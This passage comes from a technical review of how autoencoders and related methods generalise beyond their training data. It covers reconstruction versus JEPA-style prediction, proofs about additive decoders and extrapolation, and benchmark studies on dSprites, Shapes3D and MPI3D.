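The result concerns new combinations of familiar elements, since shuffling slots can't produce an animal or a size absent from training. Shuffling also assumes that slots from different scenes can be combined freely. A decoder isn't always necessary. When the new combinations were pairs of animals that never overlapped in the picture, the encoder alone reached 99.9 percent. Encoders pretrained on large image collections also did much better on new backgrounds than those trained from scratch.

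### Should a model rebuild pixels at all?

Another objection to the second premise is that reconstruction may favour the wrong information. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, a background brightness spread evenly between 0 and 100 and a whisker mark that is 0 or 1 equally often. If the autoencoder can store only one number, leaving out the brightness gives an average squared error of about 833, while leaving out the whisker mark gives 0.25. The autoencoder therefore keeps the brightness, even if the task is to recognise cats.

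Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that this happens with real photographs. They ranked directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them, the same order in which a linear autoencoder would keep them. They then trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs. Test accuracy was 45 percent with only the top directions, which explained 90 percent of the pixel variance, and 55 percent with only the bottom directions, which explained 20 percent (the two sets overlap). The autoencoders they trained also learned the top directions first and the more useful ones much later.

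In a second experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on training and test images while their classification accuracy ranged from 50 percent to almost 90. An autoencoder can therefore learn a useful code without reconstructing images less accurately, but minimising reconstruction error does not favour that code.

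The objection is weaker for images without backgrounds, where reconstruction and classification needed much the same information. The mismatch grew with cluttered backgrounds, finer distinctions between classes and higher resolution.

The main rival approach avoids pixels as targets. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the reasoning behind the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA): predicting pixels uses up capacity on texture and lighting, whereas a model that predicts a code can leave out whatever is unpredictable. For images, training works as follows:

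1. An encoder processes the visible part of an image.
2. A second encoder processes the whole image, and its code for the hidden part becomes the target t.
3. A predictor P estimates the target from the code of the visible part v, and training reduces the difference ‖P(E(v)) − t‖.
4. The weights of the second encoder slowly follow those of the first.

If both encoders gave every image the same code, the prediction would always be perfect but the code would be useless. The slow second encoder is meant to prevent this. Reconstruction doesn't have this problem, because the decoder has to rebuild each image's pixels from its code.

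In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compare reconstruction with a close relative of JEPA that gives two altered versions of the same image similar codes, to work out when each is preferable. They prove that, for linear models, the alterations can be chosen less carefully with reconstruction when the irrelevant variation in the data is weak, and with code matching when it is strong. Both methods need alterations that resemble the irrelevant variation closely enough, even with unlimited data. With unlimited labelled data, this requirement disappears.

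This fits Balestriero and LeCun's proof that, for linear denoising models, adding random noise of equal strength in every direction doesn't improve the code for any later task. Such noise gives the encoder no information about which directions to ignore. Masking can help, but they found that the best patch size varied with the dataset and that masking sometimes did harm.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on photographs with increasingly severe blur, noise or pixelation. From the mildest to the most severe level, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder fell by 25.1 percent on average. The accuracy of DINO and BYOL, two methods that match codes, fell by 10.5 and 12.4 percent. These results support the case against reconstructing pixels for changes that leave the content of an image intact.

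Defenders of reconstruction reply that some tasks need the discarded detail. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) trained several methods on the same videos, with the same encoder and number of updates. JEPA beat the masked autoencoder on all six image tests, including ImageNet, where their accuracies were 48.3 and 42.7 percent. But the masked autoencoder tracked moving points better, and it reached 86.2 percent on estimating how a camera had rotated between video frames, compared with 39.0 for JEPA. Training lasted only 80,000 updates, against roughly 500,000 for the original masked autoencoder, which may have put reconstruction at a disadvantage because useful features seem to emerge late.

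Yang and colleagues make the reply at a much larger scale, arguing that part of the problem was a decoder too small to reconstruct pixels without help from the encoder's last layers. With a deeper decoder, larger masked blocks and two billion web images, their masked autoencoder beat DINOv3, a leading method that learns in latent space, at estimating depth in indoor photographs. It still did worse than DINOv3 on ImageNet classification with a linear classifier. To test performance on new domains, they trained depth models on synthetic scenes and evaluated them on unseen datasets, with mixed results.

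Other researchers combine reconstruction with prediction rather than choosing between them. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) says it is premature to dismiss reconstruction and reports that an autoencoder with an added prediction step outperformed JEPA in the paper's own experiment. *Var-JEPA* (2026) treats JEPA's predictor as part of a variational model and combines prediction in latent space with reconstruction.

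The dispute is only indirectly relevant to generalisation beyond the training data. In most of these comparisons, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a small predictor on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test examples. They measured how useful a code is for a new task once labels are available. A code that does best in such a comparison might still fail when the images change and no new labels exist.

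### Detecting unfamiliar data and predicting on it

Autoencoders can also help detect unfamiliar inputs, a use that is easy to confuse with generalisation. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives the example of an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, which reconstructs a picture of a shoe badly. A large reconstruction error can therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Engineers use this to look for fraudulent payments or faulty machines.

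The warning is unreliable, as the point (10, 10) suggests. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with two latent numbers on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for codes with a low reconstruction error away from the training data. They found an artificial image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Such failures didn't appear in every run, but a user can't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs a given network will fail to flag.

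Even a perfect detector would not make good predictions. In the example with one latent number, suppose the training labels are 2, 4 and 6, and a predictor learns to output 2z. All the rules in this table fit the training labels exactly:

| Test point | Reconstruction error | True rule | Prediction | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 20 | 20 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | x₁ + x₂ + 5·max(0, x₁ − 3) | 20 | 55 |
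| (3, 1) | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2x₁ | 4 | 6 |

A prediction can be wrong when the reconstruction error is low, or correct when it is high, because the error depends only on the input, while the right answer also depends on how inputs relate to labels. A high error doesn't provide a diagnosis, but it may still be a useful warning, since a doctor can then look at the scan.

The two uses conflict, because a detector works only if the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, while those who hope it will help with generalisation want its code to describe them well. In another network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, Bouman and Heskes found a region of low error with few training examples nearby. The region contained a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which most people would want the network to accept.

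## What can be proved about extrapolation

Training data alone can't determine what happens outside their range, so every proof about extrapolation starts from an assumption, which determines the kind of new data the proof covers. For an autoencoder, a proof has to show both that the code contains the true factors of variation and that the decoder handles unfamiliar codes correctly, because the decoder can get new combinations of factors wrong even when the code contains the right factors.

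### Unlabelled data do not reveal the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn a disentangled representation of arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone. When two or more independent factors produce the data, infinitely many other codes have exactly the same distribution as the factors but mix them completely, so that changing one factor changes every number in the code.

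The idea of the proof is easiest to see with bell curves. Suppose size s and colour c are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, so that the pairs (s, c) form a round cloud when plotted. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

The cloud looks the same as before, and u and v are again independent and follow bell curves. A decoder that converts u and v back into s and c before drawing the picture produces the same pictures just as often. A learner sees only the pictures, so it can't tell whether s and c or u and v are the true factors. Any code it chooses mixes the factors under at least one of the two descriptions.

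If s and c were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pairs would fill a square, and rotating it would give a visibly different shape. Locatello and colleagues avoid this by stretching each factor into a bell curve, rotating, and then undoing the stretch. A picture with s = 0.84 and c = 0.5 becomes (1, 0) on the bell-curve scale, (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation and (0.76, 0.24) after the stretch is undone. A picture with s = 0.5 and the same colour gets the code (0.5, 0.5). The two pictures differ only in size, but both numbers in the code have changed. Over all pictures, the codes still fill the square evenly.

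*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that with enough labels, by contrast, even a method that copies the labels of the nearest known examples gets the right answer. Without labels, requiring the latent numbers to be independent isn't enough, since u and v are as independent as s and c.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Such a method needs an assumption about either the distribution of the factors or the way the decoder turns them into data. For example, it might assume that factors change in a particular way from one video frame to the next. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) explains that assumptions about the distribution can be enough to identify the factors but not to handle new combinations. Handling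 new combinations requires an assumption that restricts the decoder, because how often factor values occur does not determine what an unseen combination looks like.

### Additive decoders and new combinations

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders of the form

x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

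The picture x is a sum of simpler pictures, each of which depends on its own part of the code. To see what this implies, consider the brightness of one pixel when each factor has two possible values:

| | z₂ = 0 | z₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 0 | 2 | 5 |
| z₁ = 1 | 4 | ? |

Changing z₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 in the left column. In an additive decoder, it must add 2 in the right column too, so the missing value is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. We can work this out without knowing f₁ and f₂ separately.

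The answer of 7 depends on the assumption that the factors add. If they multiplied, the missing value would be 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. If the decoder had an extra interaction term c·z₁·z₂, the value would be 7 + c. This term is zero in all three observed cells, so c could be any number.

Additivity also doesn't constrain f₁ at a new value of z₁. Setting z₁ = 2 adds a third row to the table, and f₁(2) could be anything, but a single observation in that row would be enough to complete the row. For example, if the pixel is 9 at z₂ = 0, it must be 12 at z₂ = 1.

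The factors in the table are known, but an autoencoder has to find them. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that it can under certain conditions. If the true and learned decoders are both additive and the autoencoder reconstructs the training data perfectly, each part of the learned code corresponds to one part of the true code. The learned decoder is then correct for every combination of familiar values. The factors may depend on one another, whereas the theorem of Locatello and colleagues requires them to be independent.

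One further condition is that the true decoder must be sufficiently nonlinear. A pixel equal to a·s + b·c also equals

((a + b)/2)·(s + c) + ((a − b)/2)·(s − c)

so a linear decoder is additive in the mixed code (s + c, s − c) as well, and additivity can't rule that code out. A pixel equal to s² can. If p = s + c and q = s − c, then s² = (p + q)²/4, which contains the product pq/2, and no additive decoder can produce that product from p and q.

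The training combinations must also form one connected region. Otherwise the code could store the first object in one place for some pictures and in another place for the rest.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on images of two coloured balls that moved up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. An additive decoder and an ordinary one both reconstructed the training images with very little error, but only the additive one could draw the missing arrangement. On the unseen arrangements, the average rank correlation between the learned code and the true heights was about 0.90 for the additive model and 0.74 for the ordinary one.

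### Allowing some interaction

Additivity fails when objects overlap. Suppose two white balls on a black background each give the pixels they cover a value of 1. Where the balls overlap, an additive decoder produces 2, but the value in the real image is still 1 because only the ball in front is visible.

In their 2024 paper, Brady and colleagues extended the guarantee to decoders with limited interaction. They start from the idea that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, the front half of a car can't move without the back half, but the car can move without the street. Their decoders have the form

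x = f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K) + polynomial terms

where each z_k is the slot for one object, and the polynomial terms multiply numbers from different slots. The order n limits the degree of these products. With n = 1 there are none and the decoder is additive. With n = 2 it may contain terms such as c·z₁·z₂.

A decoder of this kind needs more data to pin down. Suppose we now observe 10 in the cell that was missing before, and 9 in a third row:

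| | z₂ = 0 | z₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 0 | 2 | 5 |
| z₁ = 1 | 4 | 10 |
| z₁ = 2 | 9 | ? |

The additive rule predicted 7, but we observed 10, so c = 3. In the last row the interaction term is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the missing value is 9 + 5 − 2 + 6 = 18. But a purely multiplicative rule fits the same five numbers and predicts 9 × 5 / 2 = 22.5. Allowing a wider class of decoders weakens the assumption, but these data still can't confirm it.

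Brady and colleagues prove the result for n up to 2 and conjecture that it holds for larger n. If a model within the limit has separated the slots on the training data, it also handles every new combination of familiar slot values. This is because the effect of z₁ on a pixel depends on z₂ through a polynomial of known degree, and the polynomial's values on a short interval determine it everywhere.

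The proof requires the learned decoder to respect the limit for unseen codes too, and Brady and colleagues leave open how to ensure this in practice. Their method discourages interaction only on the training data, with a penalty when one pixel draws on several slots. They tested whether it separated objects in simple computer-generated scenes, but not whether it handled new combinations. The interaction penalty helped only modestly. In scenes with up to six objects, the usual KL penalty of a variational autoencoder raised one separation score from 54.8 to 80.3, and adding the interaction penalty raised it to 83.8.

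### Why the constraint suits decoders better than encoders

Many vision models have an encoder but no decoder, so it would be convenient to impose an equivalent limit on the encoder. As mentioned in the previous section, Brady and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper that no equally simple limit exists. For an additive decoder, the limit amounts to one equation:

∂²x/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0

The equation means that the effect of z₁ on a pixel doesn't depend on z₂. It is the same at every code, seen or unseen, so an engineer can build it into the network by adding up the outputs of separate decoders, or penalise violations at any code.

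The encoder that reverses a simple decoder can be complicated. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁² + z₂², and z₁ is always the larger factor. The decoder is additive, but recovering z₁ requires the formula

z₁ = (x₁ + √(2x₂ − x₁²))/2

If we add a third pixel, x₃ = z₁, the encoder could recover z₁ by reading that pixel, using the formula, or averaging the two results. All three encoders give the correct z₁ for every image this decoder can produce, but they respond differently when a single pixel changes.

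Brady and colleagues prove that when the number of pixel values in an image is at least the cube of the number of factors, practically any first derivatives and any second derivatives at a given image are those of a correct encoder for some decoder in the class. For ten factors the threshold is 1,000 pixel values, and even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. A rule about how the encoder responds to small changes in the pixels therefore can't separate correct encoders from incorrect ones. The encoder is constrained only along the directions in which real images can vary, and those directions are unknown for unseen combinations of factors.

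Choosing a special architecture for the encoder may not help either. Brady and colleagues study images with as many pixel values as factors. They prove that if a family of encoders contains the inverse of every additive decoder and the sum of any two of its members, it can approximate every continuous function, so restricting the encoder to that family rules none of them out. The result doesn't strictly apply to neural networks of a fixed size, because the sum of two such networks may need a larger one.

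The theorem concerns constraints that someone imposes deliberately, so an encoder might still learn the right behaviour from more varied data. This would fit the better results of the pretrained encoders mentioned earlier. Even with a good decoder, the model still has to find the code for a new image, either by search or by the retraining described in the previous section.

### Turning new values into new combinations

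All the guarantees so far concern new combinations. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, deal with new values by turning them into new combinations. They write an input x as a training input x′, called the anchor, plus the difference Δ = x − x′, and train a model to predict

y = h(Δ, x′)

During training, the model predicts each training point from other training points, called anchors, so it learns how a given difference affects the output at many anchors. For a test point outside the training range, the method picks an anchor whose difference from the test point also occurred between training points. Both the anchor and the difference therefore occurred in training, but not together.

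Suppose the true rule is y = 2ˣ and the training inputs run from 0 to 3. To predict at x = 5, the method can use the anchor 3 and the difference 2:

| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = 0 | 1 | 4 |
| x′ = 3 | 8 | ? |

This is the same kind of puzzle as before. Assuming that anchors and differences combine by multiplication gives the correct missing value, 4 × 8 / 1 = 32, whereas assuming addition gives 4 + 8 − 1 = 11. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024), a paper on agents that learn from recorded data, therefore treats the method as a special case of generalising to new combinations.

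Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the answer is a dot product, f(Δ)·g(x′), of two short lists of numbers, where f(Δ) depends only on the difference Δ and g(x′) only on the anchor x′. Exponential functions need one number in each list, and sine waves need two, because sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ. The bent line from the first section does not fit the assumption, and with training data from below the bend the method would continue the straight part.

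Under this assumption, they prove that the test error is at most the training error multiplied by

κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

Here κ is large when the training data rarely contain the pairings needed to fill in the missing ones, M is a limit on the size of the answers, and σ is small when the entries of the lists are hard to tell apart in the training data. By definition, κ is at least 3. With κ = 3 and M = σ = 1, the factor is 585, so a training error of 0.001 guarantees only that the test error is below 0.585. The bound is loose, but it guarantees that the test error goes to zero as the training error does, even outside the training range.

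The method can extrapolate no further than the width of the training range, because no two training points differ by more than that. For example, a model trained on inputs from 20 to 40 can go no further than 60. In the experiments, predictions were accurate up to this limit.

The method extrapolated repeating functions well but did much worse on a polynomial. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the success to the symmetries of repeating functions, which keep the lists short. But polynomials also satisfy the dot-product condition. For example, (x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ² is a sum of three products. The failure may have come from a small σ, which would make the guarantee very weak, but Netanyahu and colleagues didn't test this.

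In a simulation, a robot arm was trained to push an object to goals on one side of a table and tested on goals on the other side. With the new method, the object ended up 0.02 units from the goal on average, compared with 0.258 for an ordinary network. The distance was 0.159 for a network that received the anchor and the difference but didn't combine them with a dot product, so restricting how the two were combined mattered. For the easier task of reaching a goal without pushing anything, a linear model did as well as the new method.

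The differences also have to be meaningful, as when subtracting the coordinates of two goals gives the direction and distance between them. Subtracting two photographs pixel by pixel gives nothing comparable. Netanyahu and colleagues suggest learning a suitable representation without labels, which autoencoders might be able to do.

### Relational Task Extrapolation

Ousherovitch and Wang extend this idea from inputs to whole tasks. Their Relational Task Extrapolator (RTE), the method behind the cannon example, learns a function Ψ(x, f, φ) that predicts the answer at x for a new task, given a known task f and a change φ. The change might shift a parameter, add a term to a polynomial, or apply a second function to f's output. If f and φ are hidden, RTE infers them from a few examples of the new task.

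The table shows some of the results as mean squared errors. The last column is for a model that received the correct known task and change.

| Test | What was new | Baseline | RTE | Correct pair given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave plus trend (error) | Steeper trend | 0.28 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| Exponential curve (error) | Faster growth | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Polynomial (error) | Higher degree | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
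| Composed functions (error) | New pairings | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Parity (accuracy) | More hidden positions | 52.9% | 66.1% | 100% |
| Text operations (accuracy) | New pairings | 30.2% | 45.3% | 76.0% |

RTE beat the baseline every time, but by very different margins. The sine wave is an especially favourable case, because the wave stays the same and only the slope of the trend changes.

The last two tests used language models with about 7 billion weights. In the parity test, the model received eight binary digits and had to predict whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions was odd. It was trained on tasks with two to five hidden positions and tested on tasks with six. RTE can solve a six-position task by taking a known five-position task and reversing its answer whenever the digit in the additional position is 1. Accuracy was 66.1 percent, which is closer to the 50 percent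 expected from guessing than to 100, although Ousherovitch and Wang describe the result as perfect recovery of the structure. Since the model made no mistakes when given the right five-position task and additional digit, the errors must have come from searching for them.

In the text test, the model had to apply two operations in a row, such as reversing a word and then removing its vowels. Its training had included each operation but not that pairing. The baseline in the table reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over 16 attempts. Unlike the baseline's prompt, RTE's also showed what the candidate operations did to the words in question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of relating tasks to one another.

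RTE also needs labels during training that show how the tasks are related. When Ousherovitch and Wang supplied only a quarter of these labels for the text test and had the model infer the rest, accuracy fell only slightly, from 45.3 to 41.7 percent. However, the model still had some correct labels to start from.

Their error bound for RTE adapts the one by Netanyahu and colleagues, with an extra factor for how quickly the answers change as the task's parameters change. It again requires a dot-product structure. They argue that composed functions often have this structure in a suitable representation, but they don't prove it for the functions in their experiments.

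### A bound for meta-learning on shifted tasks

RTE gets its guarantee by assuming a great deal about how tasks are related. Methods such as MAML don't require this assumption, and what can be proved about them on unfamiliar tasks is correspondingly weaker. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the difference between the average loss on the training tasks and the expected loss on tasks from another distribution. With n training tasks and m examples per task, the bound is

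√(2s²D(τ‖μ)) + √(2s²I(θ; Z)/(nm)) + √(2s²ΣI(Wᵢ; Zᵢ|θ)/(nm))

The number s describes how widely the loss can vary, and is at most ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. In the first term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data from the training tasks and data from the test tasks. It measures the mismatch between them and doesn't shrink as n or m grows.

The other two terms measure how closely the model has fitted its particular training data. I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. I(θ; Z) is large if the meta-learned parameters θ, such as MAML's starting weights, reveal a lot about the training tasks Z. I(Wᵢ; Zᵢ|θ) is large if the weights Wᵢ after adaptation reveal a lot about the examples of task i. Both terms shrink with more data as long as the mutual information grows more slowly than nm.

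The mismatch term alone is often too large for the bound to be useful. In the earlier example, where the ratio of hearts to squares changes from 9:1 to 1:9, D is about 1.76 and the mismatch term is about 0.94, for a loss that can't exceed 1. Even a change from 60 percent hearts to 40 percent gives a mismatch term of 0.20.

The result is no better when the test data contain new values. If the training data contain only small objects and the test data only large ones, D is infinite. If half of the test objects are small and half are large, D is ln 2 and the first term is about 0.59, but D is finite only because half of the test objects are familiar. A model that was perfect on small objects and wrong on every large one would have a loss of 0.5, which is within the bound.

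The bound is loose because it doesn't account for how the training and test tasks are related. A new task that RTE could reach from a known one would have the same bound as an unrelated task with the same divergence. The bound can't predict how well a particular model will perform, but it shows why some error may remain however many practice tasks of the same kind are added.

The paper also considers training on a broad collection of tasks and testing on a narrow part of it. The bound for this case can get worse as unrelated training tasks accumulate while the number of relevant ones stays fixed, so it doesn't support the idea that adding any kind of task will help. It also doesn't prove that performance would get worse, since a bound can rise while the true error falls.

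### How far real data meet the assumptions

The theorems on decoders best fit simple scenes made of distinct objects. Even in these scenes, polynomial interactions describe overlapping objects poorly, because a pixel changes abruptly when one object's edge passes in front of another. Lachapelle and colleagues note that the decoders normally used for such scenes aren't additive, since they weigh the objects against each other at every pixel. Their theorem also excludes images with two indistinguishable objects and factors that take only discrete values. Shape is such a factor in the images of hearts and squares, so the theorem doesn't show that an autoencoder would find it, although the table argument still applies once the factor is known.

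Brady and colleagues chose their class of decoders partly because it is the largest for which anyone has proved that the training data determine the output for new combinations. That is a good reason to study the class, but it is not evidence that a decoder in it can describe photographs. None of these guarantees applies directly to a new domain such as sketches, where we usually don't know which factors changed.

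The assumption behind Netanyahu and colleagues' method is most plausible for physical quantities with known coordinates, such as the position of a goal or the speed of a cannonball. They leave open which other real problems satisfy it.

Researchers can partly check such assumptions by holding back some observed combinations, or the outer part of the observed range, and testing whether the model predicts them. Failure would be strong evidence against the assumption, but success is weaker evidence for it because the rule may still change beyond the last observation, as it does for the bent line.

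## Image experiments with known factors

The proofs in the previous section assume that a few factors produce every image. Researchers can meet this assumption by generating the images with a program that draws every shape in every size, colour and position. They then know the exact factor values behind each image and can withhold chosen values or combinations from training.

This design also lets researchers make a fair comparison by training a second model on the same number of images, chosen at random. If that model does well and the first one doesn't, the cause is which images were missing, not how many. A method that fails on these images has not recovered the factors. However, the images usually show one object and vary in only a few ways, so a method that succeeds may have relied on their simplicity.

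### Seventeen approaches on four datasets

In 2021, Schott and colleagues used this design to compare 17 approaches, training more than 2,000 models on four datasets. dSprites contains flat black-and-white shapes, and Shapes3D contains images of a coloured object in a coloured room. CelebGlow contains faces generated by a neural network, which vary in smile, hair colour and age. MPI3D-Real has about a million photographs of objects on a robot arm, covering every combination of seven factors.

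Ten of the approaches learn to predict the factor values directly from labelled images, and three more do the same after pretraining on ImageNet. The other four, including the β-VAE, first learn a code that is meant to be disentangled. For these, Schott and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small readout network to predict the factor values from the code.

Each split made about 30 percent of the images available for training, and the new-combination split was more demanding than its name suggests. In MPI3D, the arm can take 40 positions along each of two axes. The training set included only images with the arm at one of the first six positions on at least one axis. These positions form an L-shaped strip along two sides of the square of possible positions, and the test covered the remaining 72 percent.

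The table gives R² for the β-VAE and for a plain convolutional network (CNN), which scans images with small filters and learns from labels.

| Dataset | Model | Random split | New combinations | Interpolation | New values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | β-VAE | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| dSprites | CNN | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Shapes3D | CNN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
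| CelebGlow | β-VAE | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| CelebGlow | CNN | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| MPI3D-Real | β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| MPI3D-Real | CNN | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

On MPI3D, the CNN was almost perfect on the random split but poor on the other three. On new combinations and new values, the β-VAE did slightly worse than always guessing the mean. The random-split scores on dSprites are below 1 partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its angle is ambiguous. When Schott and colleagues kept all angles below 90 degrees, the CNN reached 1.00 on the random split but only 0.53 on new combinations and 0.78 on new values.

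The exception is Shapes3D, where both models handled new combinations almost perfectly. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, wall and object are mostly in the same place in every picture, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, the network first has to find the tip of the robot arm. The researchers also repeated the MPI3D tests on computer-generated versions of the same scenes, with broadly similar results. The difficulty therefore comes more from the layout of the scenes than from real photographs.

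Pretraining on ImageNet improved results on some tests but not others. For ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, it raised R² on new values in MPI3D from 0.22 to 0.54, but R² on new combinations fell from 0.26 to 0.24.

### Drift towards the training mean

Schott and colleagues also ran tests in which only one factor took a new value. The models predicted the other factors about as well as on the random split, though with more variation. For example, if an object was larger than any in training, the models could still predict its position. Most of the error came from the factor that was out of range.

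To describe these errors, they calculated

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

In dSprites, the training images for the new-value test had horizontal positions from 0 to 24, with a mean of 12. If the true position is 30 and the model predicts 22, r is (22 − 12)/(30 − 12), or about 0.56. A correct prediction gives r = 1. Most values of r were below 1, so most predictions were too close to the training mean.

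The models also made similar mistakes. On three of the four datasets, their predictions for out-of-range factors correlated with one another at 0.57 or more, but with the true values at −0.48 or less, so the predictions tended to fall as the true values rose. Neither changing the CNN's training settings nor adding noise or blur to its training images improved this kind of extrapolation.

In another check, the readout network received the true factor values instead of a learned code. It scored an R² of at least 0.99 on every split, including on new values. This rules out the readout as the cause of the failures, but the network only had to copy its input or change its sign. Schott and colleagues point out that the check doesn't cover codes that stretch or mix the factors. It also doesn't test whether a model with a perfect code would learn the right rule for a less trivial task, such as predicting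 an object's weight from its size.

The more disentangled learned codes tended to give better predictions, with a correlation of 0.63. But the methods designed for disentanglement did worse overall than ordinary networks trained on labels.

### How new is a new combination?

A combination of properties can be new to different degrees. Suppose a test picture shows a small blue cube. If the training set contains small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes, every pair of the cube's properties is familiar and only the set of three is new. In a harder test, none of those pairs occurs in training, although each property does.

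Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, turned this into a scale. Their index c is the number of properties that can be familiar together. The small blue cube has c = 2 in the easier test and c = 1 in the harder one. When c = 0, a property itself is new. They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets and counted an answer as correct only if every property was right.

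Accuracy mostly rose with c. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were close to 100 percent accurate when at least two properties were familiar together, but did poorly at c = 1. Camposampiero and colleagues note that earlier studies had used different levels of c, so their results may disagree partly because their tests differed. No model generalised properly at c = 0, but this is limited evidence about how models handle new values, because these models were classifiers and a classifier gets no positive examples of a value that is missing from training. The numerical predictions that Schott and colleagues used are a fairer test of new values.

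The best-performing design used a separate network for each property, so that learning about colour could not alter the weights used for shape. It is expensive, with four to seven times as many weights as a single network. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper version, the Attribute Invariant Network, which separates only the first layer and shares the rest:

| Accuracy on new combinations | MPI3D | Cars3D | CLEVR |
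|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 41.6% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Separate first layers | 54.0% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Separate networks | 70.8% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

Separating the first layer raised accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points across the six datasets. However, both designs need labels for every property, and accuracy on CLEVR and Cars3D stayed around 50 percent even with a separate network for each property.

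### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

The networks in the previous comparison have no decoder. When an autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar image incorrectly, the encoder may have produced the wrong code, or the decoder may have produced a bad image from the right code.

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) found that VAEs with highly disentangled codes could draw a picture when only that exact combination of all the factors was missing from training. The VAEs failed when a whole range of combinations was missing, such as every square on the right-hand side. The researchers got the same outcome when they bypassed the encoder and gave the decoder perfectly disentangled codes, so a bad code can't be the only problem.

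In *Lost in Latent Space*, a follow-up study of the encoder, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders on a task that encourages disentanglement. The model received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. Most models achieved reasonably high disentanglement, and the researchers examined typical examples of the best ones.

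The researchers withheld from training squares on the right of dSprites images, blue and purple pill-shaped objects from Shapes3D, and cylinders in one half of the vertical range from MPI3D. When a square appeared on the right, the models typically drew an ellipse in the correct place. The encoder had already made a mistake by giving the new images codes that overlapped with those of familiar ones. This shift in the codes was clear for dSprites and Shapes3D but smaller for MPI3D.

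The two studies suggest that both the encoder and the decoder can fail, and that a code that looks disentangled on the training data may not be disentangled on new pictures. Errors were larger for shape than for position, size or colour.

### Why decoders draw the wrong picture

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines the decoder's failure in a very simple task. A network receives two coordinates, x and y, which are perfectly disentangled by construction, and has to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training set contains every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in a large central square.

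The networks still failed in the central square, usually drawing several spots instead of one. Given a new pair (x, y), a network roughly added the pictures it had learned for the same x to those for the same y, so the extra spots lined up with the correct position horizontally or vertically. The first layer kept the coordinates separate, but later layers mixed them. Liang and colleagues saw the same blending of training pictures when networks had to draw digits at unfamiliar angles.

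The formula for the spot shows what the network should have learned. If the spot has width w, the brightness at column u and row v is

exp(−(u − x)²/2w²) · exp(−(v − y)²/2w²)

The first factor is a vertical stripe at x, and the second is a horizontal stripe at y. Their product is a bright spot where the stripes intersect, while their sum is a cross. An additive decoder like those in the previous section could therefore draw the cross but not the spot, even though the two coordinates are independent.

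One remedy that Liang and colleagues tested changes the network so that each coordinate value gets its own grid, with the same layout as the image, and a penalty keeps the grids simple. With the penalty, the grids developed stripes and the network could draw spots in the missing region. Without it, the same design had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones, so choosing between the versions by their error on familiar data would have led to the wrong choice.

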